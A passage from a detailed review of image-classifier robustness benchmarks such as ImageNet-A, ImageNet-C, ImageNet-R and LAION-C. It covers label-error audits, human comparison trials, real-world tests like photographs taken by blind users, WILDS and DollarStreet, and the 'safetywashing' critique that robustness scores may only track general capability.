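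Training on photographs also helps a model slightly with drawings. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. So the variety of the training data and the data's resemblance to the test images probably both help, although a few drawings improve accuracy on drawings much more than many extra photographs do.

All the models in this experiment were small, and their accuracy was around 40 percent, while the best encoders now exceed 85 percent. Mayilvahanan and colleagues see no sign that the result would change at larger scale, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a model as large as the ones companies use.

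### Out of which distribution?

Researchers could agree on what "out-of-distribution" meant when every model was trained on ImageNet. For a model trained on much of the web, it could mean that an image is unlike ImageNet, that it has no close match in the model's training data, or that its style is missing from that data. CLIP's high score on ImageNet-R shows robustness only in the first sense. The 2023 experiment tested the second and the 2024 experiment tested the third, which is largely why their results seem to disagree. Wortsman and colleagues avoid the term for zero-shot models and write of "reference" and "shifted" distributions instead.

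The third sense may not be testable for ImageNet-A. Its photographs share no style, only the fact that a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so there is no obvious category of picture to remove from the training data.

The choice of reference also affects effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on shifted pictures with the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score. Networks trained on ImageNet have an advantage on that score that CLIP lacks, so CLIP's score may understate its general ability. The predicted accuracy on shifted pictures would then be too low, which could by itself explain some of CLIP's effective robustness.

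Zhouxing Shi and colleagues proposed a correction in 2023. They predict shifted accuracy from two ordinary scores, $x_1$ on ImageNet and $x_2$ on a test set that represents the other models' training data, such as one drawn from LAION:

$$\beta(x_1,x_2)=\operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(m_1\operatorname{logit}(x_1)+m_2\operatorname{logit}(x_2)+b\big)$$

Effective robustness is again the model's accuracy on the shifted test set minus this prediction. Each kind of model now has one test set that resembles its training data and one that does not, and under this measure much of the apparent advantage of CLIP-type models disappears.

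For someone who wants to sort a museum's drawings, the uncorrected score of 88.9 percent on ImageNet-R is the relevant one, because it makes no difference to them whether the model learned from other drawings. A researcher who wants to know whether a training method helps with new kinds of pictures needs the corrected score. Calculating it requires a sample of the training data, however, and OpenAI's 400 million pictures are private. The alternative is to test models on pictures that even the web is unlikely to contain, which LAION-C is designed to do.

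## Audits of the images and trials with human observers

A correct answer counts as an error when an image is mislabeled, and a classifier cannot reasonably be expected to name an object that people cannot make out. Several groups have therefore checked what the images in these test sets show, and a few have measured how well people recognize them.

### Cropping and zooming

Hendrycks's group described many kinds of mistake on ImageNet-A but did not measure how common each one was. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) suspected that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds caused many of them. Ten volunteers drew a box around the labelled object in each photograph. They dropped 127 photographs that showed objects from several classes or that they could not recognize even when they knew the label. The team then ran the same classifiers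 on the whole photographs and on the boxed areas alone.

| Network | Whole photograph (%) | Cropped to the object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0 | 25.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1 | 49.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7 | 59.6 |

Cropping removes the background, but it also makes the object larger in the picture the network receives. To separate the two effects, the team cropped the photographs while keeping each object at roughly its original size. ResNet-50 then got 16.9 percent right, so about two thirds of its gain came from removing the background and the rest from enlarging the object. This ResNet-50 starts at zero because ImageNet-A contains only images it misclassified, so almost any large change to the pictures would have helped it a little. The other networks' gains are better evidence of the effect of cropping. The best network still got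 40 percent of the cropped objects wrong, so many of them are hard to recognize even without the background.

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried 324 versions of every picture, at 36 sizes and nine positions, and counted a picture as correct if the network got any version right. This rule is generous, because with 200 classes and 324 independent tries, random guessing would succeed on about 80 percent of the pictures. The results for the 36 most useful zooms are more informative, because guessing would succeed on at most 18 percent.

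| Network | ImageNet-A, normal view (%) | ImageNet-A, best of 36 (%) | ImageNet-R, normal view (%) | ImageNet-R, best of 36 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8 | 31.4 | 21.1 | 47.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2 | 55.7 | 35.4 | 61.4 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 71.3 | 97.2 | 87.7 | 98.6 |

Nobody could reach these scores in practice, since picking the best zoom requires knowing the correct label. But ResNet-50 gains twice as much on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet-R, which suggests that framing matters much more on ImageNet-A. Enlarging every ImageNet-A picture and keeping only the centre, which requires no labels, raised ResNet-50's accuracy from almost zero to 14.6 percent. Taesiri and colleagues warn that a network could improve on ImageNet-A just by learning to zoom to the middle. Zooming to the centre did not help CLIP, however, so its high score probably has other causes.

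The filter itself seems to favour small objects. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran an approximate copy of it on ImageNet validation photographs of the same 200 classes. Among the correctly labelled photographs that passed, the object covered a median of 21 percent of the picture, compared with 44 percent for all photographs of those classes.

### Wrong labels and the highest possible score

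A filter that keeps images a classifier gets wrong also tends to keep images with wrong labels. In Guo's copy of the filter, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5 percent before filtering to 24.1 percent after. A stricter filter can leave an even higher share, as 61 percent of the validation images that all 66 of Guo's ImageNet-trained classifiers got wrong had a wrong label.

Graduate students had checked ImageNet-A's labels by hand. To estimate how many wrong labels they missed, Guo had one volunteer look at 200 of its pictures without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer could not decide about 60 of them and judged 14 of the other 140 labels wrong, or 10 percent. The volunteer also missed 4 of 14 errors on control pictures with known labels, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 14 percent. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each rejected 4.0 percent of a larger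 sample and agreed with one of the volunteer's 14 rejections. The volunteer never rejected a correct label among the controls, which favours the higher estimate, but the controls included only about 15 correct labels.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, used a less direct method that covers ImageNet-R as well. They had relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, so they could measure how often two very different models, GPT-5.4 and a SigLIP 2 model, agree on a wrong answer. On ordinary photographs from ImageNet-A's classes, the answer they agree on is wrong 2.57 percent of the time. On ImageNet-A the two models agree on 3,541 pictures, and their answer contradicts the label on 14.80 percent of these. The team attributes the excess to wrong labels:

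$$\hat N_{\text{wrong}}=(0.1480-0.0257)\times 3541\approx 433$$

They call this estimate a lower bound because it ignores every picture on which the models disagree. But it also assumes that the two models share real mistakes no more often on ImageNet-A than on ordinary photographs. That assumption is doubtful because the ImageNet-A pictures were chosen for confusing a network, so the true number could be lower than 433.

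| Pictures | Estimate from | Wrong labels | Implied highest score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Volkov and colleagues | At least 433 of 7,500 (5.8%) | 94.2 |
| ImageNet-A | Guo | 10% (margin of error 5 to 16%) | 90 (84 to 95) |
| ImageNet-R | Volkov and colleagues | At least 456 of 30,000 (1.5%) | 98.5 |
| ImageNet validation images, reused in ImageNet-C | Guo, using the new labels | 11.1% | 88.9 |

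Meta's Perception Encoder scores 92.6 percent on ImageNet-A and 96.5 percent on ImageNet-R. By these estimates, it could gain about two more points on each set, though its ImageNet-A score already exceeds Guo's central figure.

A model can exceed such a limit by giving the same wrong answer as the label. This happens often on ImageNet. EVA-02, a large vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet's training labels, matches 91.3 percent of the original labels on pictures that contain an ImageNet object. Given its accuracy on the correctly labelled pictures, this implies it repeats the original mistake on at least about a third of the mislabelled ones. Models trained on web captions may have learned the same confusions as the users who tagged ImageNet-A's photographs. Differences of a point or two between the best models on ImageNet-A could therefore reflect agreement with faulty labels as much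 as better vision.

### Known objects in ImageNet-O

ImageNet-O has a different fault, because some of its pictures show objects from the 1,000 standard classes. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random pictures from each popular test set of unfamiliar objects. Excluding unclear cases, they found a standard class in 20.2 percent of the ImageNet-O pictures. Some supposedly new classes overlap with standard ones, such as pickle with cucumber. Other pictures show an object from a standard class beside the main object. Three other sets had standard classes in more than half of their pictures.

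These faults especially penalize better models. In one example from the study, a vision transformer recognized a pole, a standard class, beside an empty desert road, and its justified confidence counted as an error. A ResNet-50 missed the pole and got credit for its low confidence. If a fifth of ImageNet-O's pictures show standard classes, a detector that treated those as ordinary pictures and made no other mistakes would score about 87 percent. The early networks scored between 14 and 25 percent, so these pictures explain little of their failure, but they could distort comparisons between strong detectors.

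Bitterwolf and his co-authors built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 pictures that they checked one by one. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO but still calls the older set, ImageNet-O, a "valuable benchmark".

### How well people do

The usual figure for human accuracy on ImageNet-A, about 90 percent, comes from a single sentence in the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. It is their estimate for their graduate students, but they don't say how many pictures the students classified or how they arrived at the number. The students had also memorized the classes and chosen the pictures for being clear, so the figure is best read as a rough guess about experts on pictures they had approved themselves.

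Xiao Li and colleagues ran a small test with outsiders, using a version of ImageNet-A with less background. They left out very small objects and any picture that ResNet-50 could classify once it was cropped. Four adults studied 600 ImageNet training pictures and then had to classify at least 90 percent of 200 ordinary photographs correctly. Two failed. The other two got 79.5 and 76.7 percent of 600 test pictures right, while EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp got 49.6 percent of the full set. They were both wrong on 47 pictures. That two of the four failed on ordinary photographs suggests that people find the task hard largely because they have to keep 200 classes in mind, which is not a problem for a classifier.

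*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 90 people in a darkened laboratory. They sorted pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dog and chair, which are fewer and broader than ImageNet's classes. The 17 sets of pictures included sketches, silhouettes, repainted photographs, and photographs with various strengths of noise or blur. The researchers recorded 85,120 answers and ran 52 models on the same pictures.

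The best models matched or beat people on most of the sets. A large vision transformer trained on 14 million images was more accurate than people on average over all 17 sets, and a larger training set helped more than any change in design. But Geirhos and colleagues showed people each picture for only a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that interrupts further processing in the brain. They did this because most of the networks process an image in a single pass. People who could look longer would probably do better.

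The study also compared which pictures people and models got wrong. Two observers who are each right 80 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68 percent of pictures by chance alone. Error consistency corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means no more overlap than chance. Models agreed with one another far more than with people, even when they had learned in quite different ways. Equal accuracy is therefore no guarantee that a model will fail where a person would expect it to.

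### Why ImageNet-C stopped being unfamiliar

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of trial with new distortions. They argue that blur, noise and JPEG artifacts no longer test how a model handles unfamiliar distortions, because models trained on web images have already seen them. They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar pictures. The Fréchet inception distance from LAION is about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for the new set.

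Their other evidence is that scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off. On a version with 16 broad classes, the models' average accuracy stayed near or above 60 percent even for the strongest damage, but it fell much more steeply on LAION-C. The label errors suggest that scores on the full ImageNet-C have levelled off too. A classifier that named the right object in every damaged picture would still be marked wrong on the 11.1 percent with wrong labels, giving it an mCE of about 14. DINOv3 already scores 19.6. But ImageNet-C can still separate some models, since SigLIP 2 scores 30.0.

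None of this proves that exposure to damaged pictures caused the high scores. Models may find a test easy because they saw similar pictures in training or because they generalize well, and Fanfei Li and her co-authors acknowledge both possibilities. Researchers could check the effect of exposure directly by removing blurred and noisy pictures from the training data and training again, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with drawings.

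### Six distortions the web is unlikely to contain

Fanfei Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions and applied each at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, making 131,040 pictures. They had checked by hand that each photograph fitted only one of 16 broad classes. They set the strongest level so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing.

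Nineteen students then classified 600 pictures each. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and had two more seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They received a small bonus for doing well. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. Random guessing would score about 6 percent.

| Distortion | What the software does | Average person (%) | Best person (%) | EVA-02 (%) | GPT-4o (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
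|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each small tile with another photograph of similar colour | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 28.0 |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks of the picture sideways and separates the colours | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 20.8 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, bent vertical strokes | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 18.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1 | 63.4 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 23.4 |
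| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs | 29.1 | 35.7 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | | 47.0 | 55.2 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 19.9 |

A larger model in the same family as EVA-02 has the highest overall score, 67.5 percent. A few years earlier, people did far better than the best models on distorted pictures, and ResNet-50's results show the size of that gap. Fanfei Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers.

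EVA-02 does better than the best people on average, but almost all of its advantage comes from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers, where it averages 70.2 percent and they average 46.5. On mosaic, glitched and vertical lines, the best people average 64.0 percent and EVA-02 averages 63.3. The "best person" is also a weaker standard than it sounds, because each student saw only two of the distortions, so each figure in that column is the best of about six people.

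Some of the wins may depend little on recognizing objects. At the strongest setting, stickers hide about 92 percent of the object, and the researchers suspect that models use the background still visible. EVA-02 has an advantage here because it learned which backgrounds go with which objects when it was fine-tuned on more than a million ImageNet photographs. The general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2 percent) scored above the average person but slightly below the best people. Error consistency between models and people was also no higher than about 0.4, similar to the 2021 results.

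The distortions leave enough information for much higher scores. The researchers fine-tuned a vision transformer on more than 336,000 training pictures with the same six distortions, and its average accuracy rose from 57 to 88 percent. As with ImageNet-C, the researchers ask others not to train on the test set, except for analysis.

LAION-C provides good evidence that large models can handle distortions that are unlikely to have been in their training data. Their strong results on ImageNet-C are therefore probably not due only to training on blur and noise. LAION-C is much weaker evidence about how models perform outside the laboratory. Its photographs were ordinary ImageNet pictures before software altered them, and choosing among 16 broad classes is easier than most practical tasks. The students also could not move closer or look again, as people can in everyday life. The distortions had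 to be strange to be new to the models, so few cameras will ever produce anything like them.

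## Tests on photographs from actual use

When Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, they wrote that it shows which classifiers are "preferable in safety-critical applications". Pictures covered in stickers or mosaics cannot test that claim. The studies that come closest to testing it use photographs people took for other purposes, such as mapping a street or identifying an object.

### Shopfronts and clothes

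Hendrycks and colleagues built StreetView StoreFronts from Google's street photographs so that they could change one circumstance at a time. It includes the French shopfronts on which AugMix and DeepAugment gave little or no help. An object detector cut out the shopfronts, and software and human annotators assigned each one to one of 20 business types based on its Google Maps listing. The 200,000 training pictures were taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. Each test set has 10,000 pictures. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 networks.

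| Training | Same conditions (%) | Old camera (%) | 2018 (%) | 2017 (%) | France (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2 | 28.6 | 28.3 | 27.7 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 29.2 | 57.4 |
| Restyled images | 29.9 | 31.3 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 59.3 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5 | 31.2 | 31.3 | 30.2 | 59.1 |
| AugMix | 26.6 | 28.0 | 27.7 | 26.5 | 55.4 |

Photographs from a different camera or year never added more than 1.4 points to a network's error, while photographs from France roughly doubled it. The researchers could find no consistent visible sign of the camera or the year, so those tests may have been easy because the pictures hardly changed. The language on French signs may have contributed to the increase, as well as the architecture. Nobody trained a network on French shopfronts for comparison, so some of the increase could be because they are harder for any network to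 classify.

The team could keep each copy of the dataset for only 30 days, so it compared only augmentation methods. The results do not show whether a larger network or more varied pretraining would help with the photographs from France.

DeepFashion Remixed tests how well a network recognizes clothes photographed differently from those in its training pictures. The 48,000 training pictures show garments at medium size, partly hidden, from the side or back and without zoom. Each of eight test sets changes one of these conditions. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a network ranks the right garments first.

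An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 77.6 under the training conditions and averaged 55.1 on the eight changed sets, a drop of 22.5 points. The other eight networks, which included a ResNet-152 and networks with augmentation, self-attention or pretraining, dropped by between 22.1 and 23.4 points, so their scores on the changed sets rose only about as much as their scores under the training conditions. Even Random Erasure, which deletes rectangles from training pictures to imitate hidden objects, raised the score on heavily hidden clothes only from 41.2 to 42.6. The one large gain came from pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which raised the score on clothes that nobody was wearing from 50.5 to 63.0.

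### Photographs by blind people

Blind people sometimes photograph an object with their phones and ask a remote helper what it is. In *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari (2023) turned 8,900 of these photographs into a test set with 200 ImageNet classes. Crowdworkers had already marked flaws such as blur and bad framing in most of the photographs. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 ImageNet models and counted an answer as correct if it named any labelled object in the picture. The table shows the accuracy of some of these models, taken from the paper's full results.

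| Network | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | Clean photographs (%) | Flawed photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 39.6 | 47.7 | 37.1 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 46.4 | 35.9 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 76.7 | 52.9 | 46.0 | 34.9 |
| ResNet-50 with both | 75.8 | 56.7 | 44.5 | 34.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 46.1 | 51.3 | 43.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.3 | 54.7 | 49.9 | 39.1 |
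| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 85.1 | 62.0 | 53.2 | 44.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram | 84.2 | 60.5 | 54.8 | 48.1 |

The ranking of the four ResNet-50s on flawed photographs is the reverse of their ranking on ImageNet-C. Combining AugMix and DeepAugment gained 17 points on ImageNet-C but lost 3 on the flawed photographs. There are more than 5,000 flawed photographs, so the loss is probably not due to chance. The same combination had reduced errors on blurry photographs from Flickr, so success on one set of real photographs does not guarantee success on another.

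Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari suspect that robustness methods have become too specialized in synthetic corruptions. On average, the 60 models they tested with such methods were only 0.1 points more accurate on the blind photographers' pictures than expected from their ImageNet accuracy. But that group includes networks trained on a single corruption, such as fog. AdvProp was an exception, improving accuracy on flawed photographs by 3.4 to 6.9 points for all eight sizes of EfficientNet, B0 to B7.

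On the flawed photographs, models trained on more data scored 3.7 points higher than their ImageNet accuracy predicted. When Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari instead predicted accuracy on these photographs from accuracy on the clean ones, the advantage shrank to 0.1 points. Extra data had improved accuracy on this kind of photograph in general but had not made the models more robust to flaws. The comparison probably understates the effect of flaws, because either label required the agreement of only two of five crowdworkers, and many photographs count as both clean and flawed.

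Across 90 of the models, each extra point on ImageNet-C was associated with about 0.56 extra points on flawed photographs. For blur alone, the figure was 0.42. This link may be weak partly because ImageNet-C leaves out much of what goes wrong in these pictures. Bad framing was the most common flaw (3,755 photographs), followed by blur (2,528) and rotation (1,112). The models scored about 6 points lower on blurred photographs, 14.6 lower on rotated ones and 17.5 lower on those with an obscured view, although only 169 photographs were obscured.

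CLIP models have trouble with such photographs too. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, tested 25 versions on this set, on videos by blind and low-vision users, and on two collections of web pictures. Accuracy averaged 15 points lower on the users' own images than on the web pictures. The gap ranged from 6.7 to 22.8 points and was smaller for larger networks. The web pictures show different objects from the users' images, so some of the gap may come from how hard the objects are to recognize rather than from image quality.

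Part of the problem was the type of object. In videos of single objects, accuracy was 58.9 percent for everyday things such as keys and 36.5 percent for things that only blind people use, such as guide canes. Captions in three large training collections mentioned objects for blind people 16 to 17 times less often than everyday objects. Testing on ImageNet-C cannot reveal this weakness, because all its objects belong to ImageNet's classes.

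### Homes around the world

In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) compared 98 models on photographs that households in many countries took of their own belongings. For each extra point of ImageNet accuracy, models gained 1.50 points on ImageNet-R but only 0.53 on DollarStreet, a collection from 54 countries. The researchers did not calculate this rate for ImageNet-A or ImageNet-C.

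As models improved, their accuracy also rose almost twice as fast on DollarStreet's European pictures as on its African ones. The accuracy gap between the two regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest, partly because very weak models do badly everywhere. Between the average ResNet and the best CLIP model, the gap grew only from 14.5 to 17.0 percentage points.

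More representative training pictures helped much more than scale did. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer on DollarStreet, which raised its accuracy there from 23.5 to 76.8 percent and cut the accuracy gap between regions from 17.1 to 5.5 points. Some of the gain must come from learning the collection's own categories, but accuracy also rose by 11.5 points on GeoDE, a collection of household photographs that the model had not trained on.

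### When users train on their own pictures

Hospitals and conservation groups often start from an ImageNet network and train it further on their own labelled pictures. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) did this with 19 networks on six practical tasks. For networks with ImageNet accuracy above 70 percent, the table shows how much the task score (0 to 100) rose with each extra point of ImageNet accuracy.

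| Task | Gain per ImageNet point | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Naming animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Diagnosing cassava leaf disease | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Most networks scored above 99 percent on the satellite task, which left almost no room for improvement. On the eye disease task, better network designs had stopped helping even though extra data, larger images and stronger augmentation still raised scores by at least 0.03 out of a maximum of 1.

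In a smaller experiment on the camera-trap and eye-disease tasks, pretraining a ResNet-50 with AugMix improved its ImageNet accuracy but not its task results, while pretraining with RandAugment improved both. This is only indirect evidence about the robustness sets, because Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt compared the task results with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The tests also involved little distribution shift, because the networks had trained on pictures from the same source, including the same camera locations.

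### WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which the test data come from a new hospital, camera, country or other source. Specialists in each field helped choose shifts that matter in practice. The results below are for five of the image tasks, using ordinary training. Higher scores are better, and the scales differ between tasks.

| Task | What changes | Without the shift | With the shift |
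|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Naming animals | Camera trap | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding heads of wheat | Place and time | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classifying land use, worst region | Year and region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Identifying genetic changes in cells | Laboratory batch | 39.8 | 29.9 |

A lower score in a new place does not prove that the shift caused it, since wheat that grows more densely is harder to count for any model. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues therefore kept the test pictures fixed and changed only the training pictures:

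$$\text{cost of the shift}=A(\text{mixed}\to\text{new})-A(\text{old}\to\text{new})$$

Here $A(X\to Y)$ is the score of a model trained on $X$ and tested on $Y$, and "mixed" means pictures from both the old and new sources. The wheat, land-use and cell results use this method.

Three training methods designed for distribution shift mostly failed to help. On tissue slides from the new hospital, all three scored lower than ordinary training, between 59.5 and 68.4 percent. WILDS cannot show how common large drops in accuracy are, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets that had one. For example, they left out a set of driving photographs because a change of location made no appreciable difference to accuracy. They also did not test whether models with better ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R scores lose less accuracy on the WILDS datasets.

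### Driving, medicine and farming in 2025 and 2026

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made the most direct recent comparison of synthetic and real corruptions in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested networks trained to label every pixel of a street scene using Cityscapes, a set of ordinary driving pictures. They ran the networks first on Cityscapes pictures with ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions added at medium strength, then on real photographs from ACDC, taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

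Across networks, average performance on the artificial corruptions correlated at 0.76 with performance on the real photographs. The correlation was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, perhaps because ImageNet-C's fog does not vary with distance. It was 0.27 between artificial brightness and real night scenes, which is unsurprising because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

Given the results for fog and night, Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding that researchers do not need to photograph such conditions. They also did not adjust for how well the networks did on undamaged pictures, so part of the 0.76 may only reflect that better networks do better on everything.

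Other recent studies use artificial corruptions in place of field data. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies six simulated corruptions to images of bowel tissue and reports that a ResNet-50 was more accurate than a ResNet-18 on clean images but not consistently more robust. *AgroVisNet* (2026) presents a classifier for crop diseases that is 99.6 percent accurate on clean photographs. Its developers used five corruptions to imitate field conditions without collecting new pictures, and accuracy fell to 23.9 percent at the strongest increase in brightness. Nobody measured how often real sunlight brightens photographs that much, so a farmer cannot tell from this result how often the classifier would fail.

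### The missing records

Nobody seems to have published the evidence that would settle whether scores on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R predict performance in use. Researchers would need records from working systems showing the pictures each system received, the answers it gave and the correct answers, established later. The records would have to cover many models with known scores on the three test sets. Researchers could then check whether models with better robustness scores made fewer mistakes than others with the same ordinary accuracy.

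Existing studies supply only part of the evidence that records of classifiers in actual use would provide. The pictures taken by blind people come from a real service, but human helpers answered the original questions and researchers ran the classifiers afterwards. The eye-disease classifiers that did worse in Thai clinics were in actual use, but their failure does not show whether a model with a better ImageNet-C score would have done better. Records would also show how people respond to errors, for example by taking a second photograph, and no fixed test set includes those responses.

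### Official standards

No official standard or regulatory guidance appears to name ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R. The public summaries of the most relevant documents do not mention them, though the full texts may cite them as examples. One of these documents is an overview of test methods from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021). A later part of the series, on statistical methods, was still a draft in December 2025. In March 2026 the European standards committee, CEN, began consulting on *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a draft linked to the EU's AI Act on how to evaluate computer vision systems.

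At least one testing toolkit for companies uses the idea behind ImageNet-C. AI Verify Foundation's *Image Corruption Toolbox* applies noise, blur, digital and weather effects at five strengths, much as ImageNet-C does, and measures a model's accuracy on the results. The user uploads the test pictures, so a hospital could test a model on its own scans instead of ImageNet's photographs.

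## Do the scores measure more than general capability? The safetywashing critique

Even if models with better robustness scores were shown to make fewer mistakes in working systems, the scores might only reflect general capability. A larger network trained on more pictures usually improves on ordinary ImageNet and on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R together. If every more capable model also scores higher on a safety benchmark, a higher score is not evidence of progress on safety in particular. A company could train a bigger model for commercial reasons and present the result as safety work, which critics call safetywashing. Two of these critics, Dan Hendrycks and Steven Basart, also made ImageNet-A.

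### Hendrycks's change of emphasis

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich presented ImageNet-C as a way to find classifiers suited to safety-critical work. They added the relative mCE to separate robustness from accuracy. A year later, *The Many Faces of Robustness* counted larger models and pretraining as robustness methods alongside data augmentation.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) still listed robustness as one of four main problems. AIhub's *Unsolved ML safety problems* (2021), a summary of that paper, divides robustness into adversarial examples and "long tails", meaning rare and unusual events. Its pictures of such events include a foggy road and a person partly hidden by a board, which would fit in ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A.

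The emphasis had changed by 2022, when Hendrycks and Mazeika published *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to research on existential risk (the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential). The guide's definition of robustness still covers unusual situations, but adversarial robustness is the only robustness problem among the twelve research problems it recommends. The intended readers may explain some of the change. In a comment published by the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks said he and his co-authors had kept existential risk implicit in the 2021 paper to avoid alienating people.

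The 2022 guide also introduced the idea of a capabilities externality, a gain in general capability that comes as a side effect of improving a safety score. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the effect of such gains on overall safety unclear, because a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. They advise researchers to measure a method's effect on both its safety score and general capability, and suggest ImageNet accuracy as one measure of general capability. They advise the most cautious researchers to look for methods that leave general capability almost unchanged.

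Results from *The Many Faces of Robustness* illustrate this distinction. Training a ResNet-50 with both AugMix and DeepAugment counts as a clear gain in robustness by the 2022 standard, because mCE fell sharply and ordinary accuracy did not rise. Switching to a ResNet-152 is a mixed result, because both scores improved. Pretraining is also mixed, and Hendrycks and Mazeika cite it as an example of capabilities work that happens to improve robustness.

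One of the three pillars of *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts, was that safety research should advance general capabilities as little as possible. In the fifth post, *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) assessed how much general progress would help each research area and how much each area would help general progress. They thought general progress barely helped adversarial robustness. They also distinguished robustness from ordinary accuracy, pointing out that Tesla had used petabytes of driving data without solving the problem. For language models, however, they wrote that natural adversarial examples crafted by people seemed to improve general capability. Such examples are the closest equivalent in language to the photographs in ImageNet-A.

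### Turning many tests into one capability score

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues set out to replace judgements of this kind with measurements. Hendrycks supplied the idea and made the main decisions about how to present it. The team began with 26 chat models, trained to follow instructions, and 27 base models without that training. They gave each model twelve tests of general capability, such as mathematics problems, medical questions and common-sense reasoning.

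The results form a table $B$ with one row per model and one column per test. Ren and colleagues rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted more because of its units. They then used principal component analysis to find the set of weights $w_j$ (with squares adding up to 1) for which the weighted total varies most from model to model. That total is the model's capabilities score:

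$$\text{capabilities score}_i=\sum_{j=1}^{12}B_{ij}\,w_j$$

This one number accounts for 70.8 percent of the variation in the chat models' results and 78.3 percent in the base models'. Models that do well on one test mostly do well on the others, so a single score loses less information than one might expect.

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by safety score, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If there are $n$ models, no ties, and model $i$'s two ranks differ by $d_i$, it is

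$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation is 1 (100 percent) when the two rankings are identical, near 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40 percent low. For comparison, they give a correlation of 81.5 percent between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, and they found an average of 67.5 percent between pairs of their own capability tests. They also compared safety scores with the computing power used in training, and usually got similar results.

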